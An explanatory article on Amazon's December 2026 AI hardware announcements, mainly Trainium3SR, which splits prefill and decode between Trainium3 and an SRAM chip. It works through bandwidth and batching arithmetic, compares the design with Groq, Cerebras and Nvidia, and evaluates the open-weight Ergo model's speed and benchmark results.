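# Amazon's Trainium3SR, Trainium4 and Graviton5 chips, and AWS's dependence on Nvidia

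## Amazon's chip group and what it announced in December 2026

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip group, designs general-purpose processors, networking cards and accelerators, which do the arithmetic for AI models. These chips run in the data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power. In early December 2026, at AWS's yearly re:Invent conference in Las Vegas, Amazon presented Trainium3SR, a system for fast AI output; new performance figures for Trainium4, an AI chip due in 2027; and new servers with its Graviton5 processor. It also released Ergo, a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download.

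Customers have so far rented these chips through AWS. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Amazon is now pushing to sell them to outside buyers as well.

The chips could also reduce AWS's dependence on Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the usual hardware for large AI models. AWS doesn't need to buy a GPU for work that runs on an Amazon accelerator. But it is still buying them, and in the keynote where he spoke about Trainium4, AWS chief executive Matt Garman also introduced servers with Nvidia's newest GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

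### From server cards to AI chips

Annapurna's first work with Amazon was for EC2, the server rental service AWS launched in 2006, not for AI. Most EC2 customers rent a virtual server, which is a share of a physical machine that software presents as a whole one. The shares are never perfectly separate, because tenants compete for the processor's caches (small, fast memories) and its input and output channels. Some customers kept asking for the performance of a dedicated machine. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of AI models and chips, gave this account at an industry conference in September 2026, and Amazon (2026) published a summary. His team concluded that software alone would not solve the problem.

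The result was Nitro, dedicated hardware that handles virtualization, networking and security, leaving a server's main processor free for customers' work. Amazon also designed it to keep everyone, including its own employees, from accessing customers' data, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Annapurna Labs was still a separate company when it began working with AWS on Nitro, according to Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips*. Amazon bought Annapurna in 2015.

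Amazon next built a general-purpose processor, Graviton, which appeared in 2018. Around 2016, the yearly gains from shrinking transistors were slowing, and Amazon had years of detailed measurements from its own web services and databases to base a design on. DeSantis argued that such measurements are a better guide than microbenchmarks, which are small synthetic tests of single operations. Graviton uses the Arm architecture, which was common in phones, but Amazon points out that no major cloud provider had yet deployed it at scale in a chip of its own.

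Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, suited the models of roughly 2018 to 2021. Large language models then created different demands, which Amazon addresses with its Trainium line. Despite their name, Trainium chips do both training and inference. Bedrock, the AWS service that lets customers use AI models without managing servers, runs most of its inference on Trainium, according to Schultz in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*.

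Amazon says every chip began with a customer's problem, which is a convenient account for a company with chips to promote. The order of the chips is clear, and RedMonk, an analyst firm, also credits Annapurna with all four families. Since a reorganization in December 2025, the group has belonged to a unit under DeSantis, outside AWS.

### How a language model runs on a chip

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets them by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights little by little. Inference means using the finished model to produce an answer. Amazon says training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, but DeSantis expects most AI computing to go to inference. He includes in inference the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, a form of training in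 which the model tries tasks and learns from the results.

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. They answer a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache and rereads them for each new token.

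The two phases strain different parts of the chip. During prefill, the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for every token of the prompt, perhaps thousands, before it needs the next weight, so the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. During decode, the chip must fetch the weights again for each new token. For a single user, it does very little arithmetic with each weight and spends most of the time moving data. Its speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is how much data it can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, called memory bandwidth the biggest bottleneck in AI when he interviewed DeSantis in September.

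Accelerators have two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, in the same package. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor chip itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much area that a chip can hold only a little of it. Trainium3, Amazon's current AI chip, shows the proportions. Each of its cores has 32 megabytes of local SRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, and the chip has eight cores. That makes 256 megabytes, against 144 gigabytes of HBM, or more than 500 times as much. (The chip has a second level of SRAM as well, so the true ratio is somewhat smaller.)

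Number formats matter for the same reason. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits (one byte) and FP4 in 4. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes up about 100 gigabytes in FP8 and 50 in FP4, which halves the data the chip has to fetch at each step. Fewer bits also mean less precision, since 8 bits can distinguish at most 256 values and 4 bits only 16. Trainium3 uses variants called MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, and this recovers part of the lost precision. It also has circuits for storing weights in 4 bits while calculating in 8, which AWS says doubles the effective rate at which weights load.

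### Trainium3's figures

AWS put Trainium3 on general release on 2 December 2025. It was the company's first AI chip made on a 3-nanometer process, a manufacturing generation with very small, dense transistors. The "3-nanometer" label does not measure any one part of the chip. AWS rents the chips out in what it calls UltraServers, each of which connects up to 144 Trainium3 chips to work as one machine. The figures below come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

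| | One Trainium3 chip | UltraServer with 144 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at FP8 | 2.52 petaflops | 362 petaflops |
| Memory (HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM) | 144 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 706 TB/s |

The right-hand column is the left-hand one multiplied by 144. These are peak rates, and no real program keeps every circuit busy all the time.

At 2.52 petaflops and 4.9 terabytes per second, Trainium3 can perform about 514 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from HBM. An FP8 weight is one byte, and using it for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Each fetched weight must therefore be used for roughly 257 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt far exceeds that in a model that uses all its weights for every token. In decode for one user, each fetched weight is used for only one token,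 so the arithmetic units run at less than half a percent of their capacity.

Operators partly avoid this by batching, or generating answers for many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Batching raises the chip's total output and lowers the cost per token, but it does not make any single answer arrive faster. Each user also has a separate KV cache, so KV cache traffic still grows with the number of users.

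Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a chip can generate text for each user. Reading all 144 gigabytes of a chip's memory takes about 29 milliseconds. A model that filled that memory, used every weight for each token and produced one token per pass could therefore generate at most about 34 tokens per second on one chip, however fast the arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models can run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the chip has less to read. Splitting a model across many chips also raises the limit, because each chip reads its own share at the same time.

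Spreading a model across chips only works if they can exchange results quickly, which the wiring of an UltraServer lets them do. The larger version of the Trainium3 UltraServer uses NeuronSwitch-v1, a set of switches connecting every chip to every other. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* lists 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth per chip for this traffic, less than half of each chip's bandwidth to its own memory. Amazon said at the launch that delays between chips are just under 10 microseconds. Engineers call a group of accelerators with such fast links a scale-up domain. AWS joins UltraServers into clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips over another network it designed for this purpose.

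AWS has not revised Trainium3's figures since the launch. Its pages for the chip in August and October 2026 still listed the same memory and bandwidth, and the same 362 petaflops for a full UltraServer. Outside testers have since made their own measurements, and SemiAnalysis found that Trainium3 delivered better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300.

The multiples that Amazon quotes need more careful reading than the raw figures. At the launch, AWS advertised up to 4.4 times the performance of Trainium2, the previous generation, and 3.9 times the memory bandwidth. Those numbers compare whole UltraServers, and a Trainium2 UltraServer has fewer than half as many chips as the newer one. Per chip, the gain is up to 2 times in FP8 arithmetic and 1.7 times in bandwidth. Both comparisons are correct, and a customer who rents a whole UltraServer may well care more about the server-level figures.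 The energy efficiency claims are less clear. Amazon's launch post gave a fourfold improvement for the UltraServer and, further down, a 40% improvement for Trainium3 over "previous generations", but didn't explain how the two figures fit together.

### The announcements of 1 to 3 December 2026

Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists Ergo, Trainium3SR, Trainium4, a Graviton5 server type called C9gn, and Nitro v7 among the conference's main news, though two of the five are less new than the list makes them appear.

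Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, in the same post that launched Trainium3, and set performance targets for it. In December 2026 Garman said that the chip was doing better than projected and gave higher figures. Amazon introduced Graviton5 at the same conference a year earlier. AWS opened the first servers with it to early users on 4 December 2025 (AWS, 2025), and Amazon announced their general release in June 2026. In December 2026 AWS widened the choice of Graviton5 instances, its word for the server types it rents out. C9gn is for work that needs a lot of network traffic, at up to 600 gigabits per second. For databases, chip design and similar work, AWS is adding instances with up to 120 terabytes of local storage and others with up to 3 terabytes of memory, according to Dotson.

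The new Trainium3SR pairs Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a second chip that relies on SRAM and handles decode, where bandwidth is the constraint. Amazon demonstrates the system's speed with Ergo, which is also new. Nitro v7, a networking and security card, can carry 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the sixth generation. It is also in the new Nvidia servers that Garman introduced, so even AWS's Nvidia machines contain Annapurna hardware.

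The word "preview" has two meanings in these announcements. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, which means that some customers can already use it while others wait for Amazon to add capacity. The "Trainium4 preview" in Amazon's list is only an early look at a chip that nobody can rent yet.

| Product | Role | First announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3SR | System for fast inference: Trainium3 for prefill, an SRAM chip for decode | December 2026 | Limited preview, with more capacity to come over the next few months |
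| Trainium4 | Next AI chip, for training and inference | December 2025 | In development; Amazon expects the first UltraServers in production in the second half of 2027 |
| Graviton5 instances (C9gn and others) | General-purpose computing, with extra networking, storage or memory | Processor in December 2025, these instances in December 2026 | New instances; the first Graviton5 instances have been on general release since June 2026 |
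| Nitro v7 | Networking, virtualization and security card | December 2026 | In the new C9gn and Nvidia-based servers |
| Ergo | Open-weight language model for software engineering and AI agents | December 2026 | Weights available for download |

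## Trainium3SR, a system with a separate chip for generating output

A chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is fixed. Trainium3's ratio suits prefill much better than decode, so Trainium3SR adds a second chip for decode.

Sources differ on whether "Trainium3SR" means the whole system or only the new chip. Dotson describes a system that pairs the two chips, but also gives a speed for Trainium3 and Trainium3SR "together", which only makes sense if the name belongs to the new chip. Dolejš's *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, in the Czech magazine Computertrends, also uses it both ways. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) uses it for the combination, and The Information's *Amazon Chases Google's TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* refers to "a server chip system". A Chinese report from the conference, 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), uses it for the chip alone. The system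 sense fits most descriptions of the launch, and the new part can then be called the SRAM chip. However, AWS also plans to use the SRAM chip with Trainium4, and "Trainium3SR" would be an odd name for that pair.

### Why decode needs different hardware

Trainium3 needs to process about 257 tokens per fetched weight to keep its arithmetic units busy. A long prompt usually provides enough tokens, but mixture-of-experts models need longer prompts than other models do. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and select a few of them for each token. According to Xie and colleagues, Ergo selects 8 of 256 experts and adds one that every token uses. Each of the 256 therefore processes one token in 32 on average.

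With a 2,000-token prompt, each expert processes about 63 tokens, so the chip still spends most of its time waiting for memory. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 8,200 tokens, whether in one prompt or several shorter ones processed together. Coding agents' prompts easily reach that length because they include whole files and records of earlier steps.

In decode, only batching can produce more tokens per fetch of the weights, but each added user brings a KV cache that must also be stored and read. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters in FP8, uses all of them for every token, and needs a 1-gigabyte KV cache for each user. One Trainium3 has room for the weights and 44 caches. At each step, it must read the weights and every user's cache once, at 4.9 terabytes per second.

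| Users at once | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 20.6 ms | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 110 GB | 22.4 ms | 45 | 445 |
| 40 | 140 GB | 28.6 ms | 35 | 1,400 |

With 40 users, the chip produces 29 times as much text as with one, so each token costs about a twenty-ninth as much. Each user waits 39% longer per token because the chip has 39 more caches to read. Longer conversations need larger caches, which lengthen the wait and leave room for fewer users. With caches of 3 gigabytes, 14 users would fill the memory. Even 44 users are far fewer than the 257 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy.

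Batching slows each user down more in a mixture-of-experts model. For one user, the chip reads 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. Sixteen users whose tokens select experts at random need about 102 different experts, which is almost 13 times as much reading for 16 times as many tokens, so batching saves very little at that size. With 256 users, nearly every expert is in use and each fetch serves about eight tokens, so the cost per token drops. But the chip must read 32 times as much expert data at each step as it would for one user.

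An operator can therefore run large batches to lower the cost per token, or small batches to get faster answers. The extra bandwidth of SRAM makes this tradeoff less severe.

A single chip with faster memory could handle both prefill and decode, but a long new prompt would then delay users who are in the middle of an answer. Operators can cut the prompt into pieces and alternate between the phases, but every piece still takes time away from decode. Separate chips keep prefill from interrupting decode and let the operator decide how many chips each phase gets.

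That decision risks leaving one group of chips idle when demand shifts, because summarizing long documents takes mostly prefill, while long chains of reasoning take mostly decode. 智东西 reports that AWS promotes Trainium as hardware that customers can move between training and inference when their needs change. A chip with little memory that specializes in decode would be much harder to reassign.

### How a request moves through the system

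Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the prompt, including the relevant code, is 100,000 tokens long. The prompt first goes to a group of Trainium3 chips, which hold the model's weights in HBM. They process it and build the KV cache.

Processing the prompt with a model that has 55 billion active parameters, Ergo's number, takes about 11 million billion operations, at two operations for each parameter and token. Sixteen Trainium3 chips running at their peak rate would take 0.27 seconds. The real time would be longer, because no chip runs at its peak rate throughout and because this count leaves out attention, the part of each layer that compares a token with earlier ones.

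The work then passes to the SRAM chips, which need the results of prefill to continue the answer. These results are in the KV cache. In the design that AWS presented on 3 December, the work travels over EFA (Elastic Fabric Adapter), AWS's fast network between servers, according to 智东西.

For each token, every layer of the model adds two sets of numbers to the cache, the keys and the values. In an example model with 60 layers that each store 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 one-byte numbers, the cache grows by 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 bytes, or about 123 kilobytes, per token. The 100,000-token prompt would produce a cache of 12.3 gigabytes.

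Models can reduce this with sliding-window attention, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens and can discard the rest. Ergo has three such layers for every one that attends to the whole text, Xie and colleagues report. At that ratio, the cache in the example would shrink to just over 3 gigabytes. That is useful for a system with scarce memory, and Amazon designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, according to 智东西.

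A connection at the speed of one Nitro v7 card, 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second, would move the smaller cache in about 15 milliseconds and the larger one in about 61. The chips can also start sending the first layers' results while they compute later ones. The delay is acceptable because the cache moves only once per answer. The weights have to reach the arithmetic units again for every token, and fetching even 55 gigabytes of them over the same connection would take more than a quarter of a second each time.

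The SRAM chips then generate the answer token by token, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache. A chatbot is finished once the answer is complete, but an agent often stops to run a program or search through files. In AWS's design, Graviton5 processors run these tools. The model has to process the tool's output as new text, so the work returns to Trainium3 for another round of prefill, followed by another handover to the SRAM chips.

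If the system has kept the earlier cache, it only has to process the new text. Trainium3 also needs cache entries for the text the SRAM chips have generated since, so the system must either send these back or recompute them. An agent that makes dozens of short tool calls will therefore gain less from fast decode than one that writes long stretches of code without stopping.

Customers who use Ergo through Bedrock do not have to manage any of this. The faster option on Bedrock is called Turbo mode, and Amazon will announce its price later, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). Amazon plans to adapt more Bedrock models to the system over time, including models from partners.

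### Fitting a whole model into SRAM

SRAM takes up so much area because it usually needs six transistors to store one bit, whereas HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor. HBM can also stack layers of memory, but SRAM uses space on the chip's surface that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

No ordinary chip can therefore hold a large model in SRAM. Amazon instead spreads the model over a group of chips that together hold all of it, according to *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Once loaded, the weights stay in SRAM, so no chip has to fetch them from outside during decode.

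The simplest way to divide a model is by layers. One chip holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and each token passes through the chips in order. This solves the capacity problem, but only one chip at a time works on a given user's token, so adding chips doesn't make that user's answer arrive faster. The other chips can serve other users meanwhile.

The alternative is to cut every layer into slices and give each chip one slice. All the chips then read their weights at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. But they have to combine their partial results before the model can continue, typically twice per layer. A model with 60 layers would then need 120 exchanges per token. At 10 microseconds each, about the delay Amazon gave for Trainium3's links, the exchanges alone would take 1.2 milliseconds. A system that produced one token per pass could not exceed about 830 tokens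 per second, even with infinitely fast memory. At 1 microsecond per exchange, the limit would be about 8,300 tokens per second.

The network between the SRAM chips therefore matters almost as much as the SRAM. Real systems usually combine both ways of dividing a model. Going by Dolejš and Dotson's account of its launch material, Amazon has not said how Trainium3SR divides a model.

Ergo illustrates how many chips such a group might need. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes in FP4. Each token uses only 55 billion of them, but the system has to store them all because the next token may use any expert. Four Trainium3 chips have enough HBM for that. If the new chip had only as much SRAM as the eight cores of a Trainium3, 256 megabytes, storing Ergo would take more than 2,100 chips. Amazon's chip presumably has more, since it is designed around SRAM, but even with four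 times as much, the group would need over 500 chips.

KV caches also need space. At 3 gigabytes per user, one Trainium3 with no weights on it could store the caches of 48 users. In an SRAM system with 256 megabytes per chip, each user's cache would take up about 12 chips. Such a system can therefore serve fewer users at once, and each has to pay for a larger share of the hardware.

The cost per answer rises less than these numbers suggest, because a user whose answer arrives five times sooner also makes room for the next user five times sooner. Reading from SRAM also takes less energy per bit than reading from HBM, because the data travels a much shorter distance, and Amazon describes the system as more power-efficient. Whether these savings make up for the cost of the extra chips depends on how busy the chips are, and will be hard to judge until Amazon announces a price.

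Fast decode is most useful when a person is waiting for the answer or an agent has to complete many steps in sequence. When a million documents are being processed overnight, the speed of any single answer doesn't matter, and running large batches on Trainium3 would probably remain cheaper.

### The published specifications

In its short account of the hardware, Amazon describes two chips, one high-speed scaling network and one software development kit (SDK), Dolejš reports. Amazon says that integrating them allows optimizations that would be impossible with separate components. A company that controls both chips and the model can plausibly tune them better, but Amazon gives no measurement of how much the integration contributes.

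Ergo produces up to 2,200 tokens per second on Trainium3SR and more than 400 on Trainium3 alone. According to 智东西, AWS also showed tests with several models in which Trainium3SR was the fastest system, at thousands of tokens per second.

Neither Dotson nor Dolejš gives the new chip's SRAM capacity, its bandwidth, the number of chips in a system or their power consumption. Some of this was evidently still secret after the launch. On 4 December, Xie and colleagues advertised their article as containing details that Amazon "has not yet disclosed", listing the SRAM chip first.

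LeMagIT's headline calls the memory 58 times faster, presumably than Trainium3's HBM. If the comparison is between single chips, the SRAM chip can read about 284 terabytes per second (58 × 4.9). If it is between a full Trainium3SR system and a Trainium3 UltraServer with 144 chips, the system can read about 41,000 terabytes per second in total. Both are possible for SRAM hardware, so we can't tell from the number alone which comparison is meant.

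Memory that is 58 times faster speeds up output by much less than 58 times, because reading memory is only part of the work. Suppose that it takes up 83% of the time per token on Trainium3, and that everything else, such as arithmetic and exchanges between chips, stays the same. Reading memory 58 times faster cuts that 83% to 1.4% of the original time, while the other 17% remains. The total is then 18.4% of the original time, which makes output about 5.4 times faster. That is close to the gain Amazon reports for Ergo. The 83% is only an assumption that happens to fit, but it shows that the reported gain is compatible with memory that is 58 times faster.

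### Groq, Nvidia and Cerebras

Amazon came late to this kind of hardware. The American startups Groq and Cerebras had been selling fast inference from SRAM-based machines for years. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. In March 2026 Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU, an SRAM chip that it installs in racks of 256.

The designs differ mainly in chip size. Groq uses many small chips, while Cerebras makes a single chip out of nearly a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut dozens of large chips. This keeps far more of the traffic on one piece of silicon. The table compares them with Trainium3, using the manufacturers' figures and a model of Ergo's size in FP4, and counts only the space for the weights.

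| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed for 550 GB | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 (HBM) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 4 | 29 milliseconds |
| Groq's first LPU (SRAM) | 230 MB | 80 TB/s | about 2,400 | 2.9 microseconds |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU (SRAM) | 500 MB | 150 TB/s | 1,100 | 3.3 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 13 | 2.1 microseconds |

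SRAM is appealing because it is fast to read. As the last column shows, all three SRAM chips can read their entire contents roughly 10,000 times as fast as Trainium3 can read all of its HBM. In practice the advantage is much smaller, because arithmetic and communication between chips then limit the speed. If LeMagIT's figure refers to chip-to-chip bandwidth, Amazon's SRAM chip has nearly twice as much of it as Nvidia's. The number of chips a model needs would still depend on the memory capacity of each one.

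Nvidia also divides the work differently, with its GPUs taking part in decode as well as prefill. During decode, the GPUs keep the KV cache in their HBM and compute attention, while the Groq chips compute the experts. This saves scarce SRAM, but the GPUs and Groq chips have to exchange data at every layer for every token. Trainium3SR, as 金融界 and Dolejš describe it, leaves all of decode to the SRAM chip. This requires one large handover instead of thousands of small ones, but room has to be found for the cache.

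The most similar system to Trainium3SR is one that AWS announced with Cerebras in March 2026. It uses Trainium for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines, each with one WSE-3, for decode. EFA connects the two, and the companies planned to offer the system through Bedrock from AWS's own data centers. AWS had therefore already chosen to split the phases and run prefill on its own chip before it presented its own SRAM chip. With Trainium3SR, Amazon can also use its own hardware for decode instead of buying from Cerebras or Nvidia.

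## Ergo and the claim of 2,200 tokens per second

Amazon advertises Trainium3SR mainly by citing the speed of one language model, Ergo, which it says generates up to 2,200 tokens per second on the system. That speed depends on the model as much as on the chips.

### Who made Ergo and why

Ergo is the first model from Amazon Frontier Model Research (FMR), a team that Amazon formed 11 months before the launch (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Pieter Abbeel, who joined Amazon when it bought the robotics startup Covariant, leads the team. Amazon is winding down most of Nova, its earlier line of closed models, and moving the resources to FMR (The Next Web, *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*). FMR is part of DeSantis's unit, so he is responsible for both Ergo and the chips Amazon uses it to advertise.

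Ergo, which Amazon built for software engineering and agents, handles only text, so it can't read a screenshot. It can take in about a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000 in one answer, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

Amazon (2026) says in its announcement that customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, gave a more strategic reason in 金融界: no American company with Amazon's reputation was offering such a model. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Amazon's chief executive has told investors that customers worry about depending on China. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, also thinks Amazon wants to turn models into a commodity because it has its own chips. If good models are free, customers can spend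 more on the computing power to run them, which AWS sells.

The license lets anyone run Ergo, modify it and build it into a product for free. According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, a company needs a separate agreement only if it sells hosted access to the model and its corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) does not count the license as open source because of such conditions. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy.

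Ergo is not tied to Amazon's chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure at first how easily others could run it, since Amazon had optimized it for its own hardware. Two days later, the price comparison *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers offering it. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, 10% less than Bedrock. The open-source project vLLM, whose software many companies use to run models, also published a post, co-written by FMR, on its support for Ergo. Customers can therefore use Ergo without Trainium, so AWS still has to attract them to the chip with speed or price.

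### A conventional design with a few choices that help the hardware

Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, which cuts both the arithmetic and the parameters read from memory to a twentieth. We can work out roughly where those 55 billion are from the published numbers. The 248 experts that a token doesn't use in each layer must account for the other 1,045 billion parameters, so each expert has about 4.2 billion, counted across all layers. The eight experts selected for a token therefore have about 34 billion. The remaining 21 billion are in attention, the shared expert and a few smaller parts, which are used for every token.

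Besides its sliding-window layers, Ergo uses grouped-query attention to keep the KV cache small. Several of the parallel searches that a layer makes through the earlier text share one set of stored keys and values. If eight searches share a set, the cache is an eighth of the size.

The least common choice is inside the experts. An expert is a small network that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to the results, and multiplies them by another matrix. Most open models use a version called SwiGLU, which has three matrices. Ergo uses ReLU-squared, which has two:

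- SwiGLU: output = W₃ · (swish(W₁x) × W₂x)
- ReLU-squared: output = W₂ · max(0, W₁x)²

Swish is a smooth curve that pushes negative numbers toward zero but rarely makes them exactly zero. With matrices of equal size, ReLU-squared needs a third fewer weights, though a designer can use that saving to make the matrices larger. ReLU-squared is also so simple that a chip can apply it as part of the first multiplication instead of in a separate step.

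ReLU-squared also turns every negative number into exactly zero. Weights multiplied by zero don't affect the result, so the chip could skip them. If half the numbers were zero, it could skip half of the second matrix, or a quarter of the expert's weights. For Ergo, that would save reading about 8 billion weights per token. The saving shrinks in large batches because each user's token has zeros in different places. It also requires hardware that can skip scattered weights efficiently. Xie and colleagues found no other leading open model that uses ReLU-squared.

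They call the rest of the design very conservative, with no architectural ideas more recent than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. They mean this partly as praise, since FMR concentrated on its training data instead. Ergo also rescales intermediate values often, to keep them within a narrow range. This stabilizes training and makes the weights easier to store in 4 or 8 bits, because fewer extreme values have to fit into the format.

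One such step controls how each layer adds its result to the running total that passes through the model. If two uncorrelated quantities each have a variance of 1, multiplying one by a and the other by b and adding the results gives a variance of a² + b². Ergo uses this rule to choose a and b so that the variance stays the same from layer to layer.

### How good the model is

Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones, and ran most of the tests itself. The table gives some of the scores. Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was the best American open-weight model before Ergo. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

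| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 12.9 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
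| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests the most objective because it kept their tasks out of training. This helps because public test tasks can end up in any model's training data. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, and they may well suit Amazon's own model better than a competitor's.

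The outside tests are consistent with the public results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives Ergo 38 points on its Intelligence Index and Kimi 47, according to KIberblick, though Lambert puts Kimi in the low 40s. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index also covers science and general knowledge, so it measures more than what Amazon built Ergo for. On Agent Arena, which ranks models on agent tasks, Ergo is 32nd overall and first among American open-weight models, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

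Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in time by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each model's score on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) before 3 December. Kimi, at 337, was 93 days behind. DeSantis has acknowledged that the best closed models are better.

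Ergo is thus a strong model, and Amazon didn't get its speed by shrinking a model until it couldn't do serious work. Customers who want the best answers will still use a closed model, at least for difficult tasks.

### The bandwidth that 2,200 tokens per second requires

Without the SRAM chips, Ergo's speed is more than 400 tokens per second. 金融界 describes 2,200 tokens per second as close to five times the speed without the chips, which would put the slower speed at around 450.

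Both are presumably speeds for a single answer. A total of 2,200 across many users would be unremarkable, because the 100-billion-parameter model in the batching example would produce 1,400 tokens per second across 40 users on just one Trainium3.

If each parameter takes one byte, the chips have to read 55 gigabytes of weights for each token. At 2,200 tokens per second, that is 121 terabytes per second, as much as about 25 Trainium3 chips can read from their HBM. With 4-bit weights, the chips would need half that bandwidth.

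Ergo's files point to a less favorable number. Amazon offers a 4-bit version of 626 gigabytes, an 8-bit version of 1.17 terabytes and a 16-bit version of 2.22 terabytes, according to TrustList. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the 4-bit version would be 550 gigabytes. Scaling factors explain part of the difference, because the MXFP4 format adds 8 bits for every 32 weights. The remaining difference is consistent with storing only the selectable experts in 4 bits and everything else in 16. The size of the 8-bit version is also consistent with keeping everything but those experts in 16 bits.

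The parts that stay in 16 bits would be the 21 billion parameters that every token needs. They take up about 43 gigabytes, and the eight selected experts add about 18. Generating a token from the 4-bit file would therefore require reading about as much data as with a model stored entirely in 8 bits. Amazon may use a more compact version on its own servers, so the table shows all three possibilities.

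| How the weights are stored | Read per token | Bandwidth at 400 tokens/s | Bandwidth at 2,200 tokens/s | Equivalent in Trainium3 chips at 2,200 | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in 8 bits | 55 GB | 22 TB/s | 121 TB/s | 25 | 1.1 TB |
| All in 4 bits | 27.5 GB | 11 TB/s | 61 TB/s | 12 | 0.55 TB |
| Selectable experts in 4 bits, the rest in 16 | about 61 GB | 24 TB/s | 133 TB/s | 27 | 0.63 TB |

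The lower speed of 400 tokens per second is easy to believe. At 8-bit precision, Ergo fits on eight Trainium3 chips, which can together read 39 terabytes per second. That would allow at most about 710 tokens per second for one user, so 400 is 56% of the limit.

Trainium3 also has enough raw bandwidth for the higher speed, even without SRAM. An UltraServer with 144 Trainium3 chips can read 706 terabytes per second, almost six times what 2,200 tokens per second would require at 8-bit precision. Something else must therefore limit Trainium3 at this speed, most likely the time its chips spend exchanging results.

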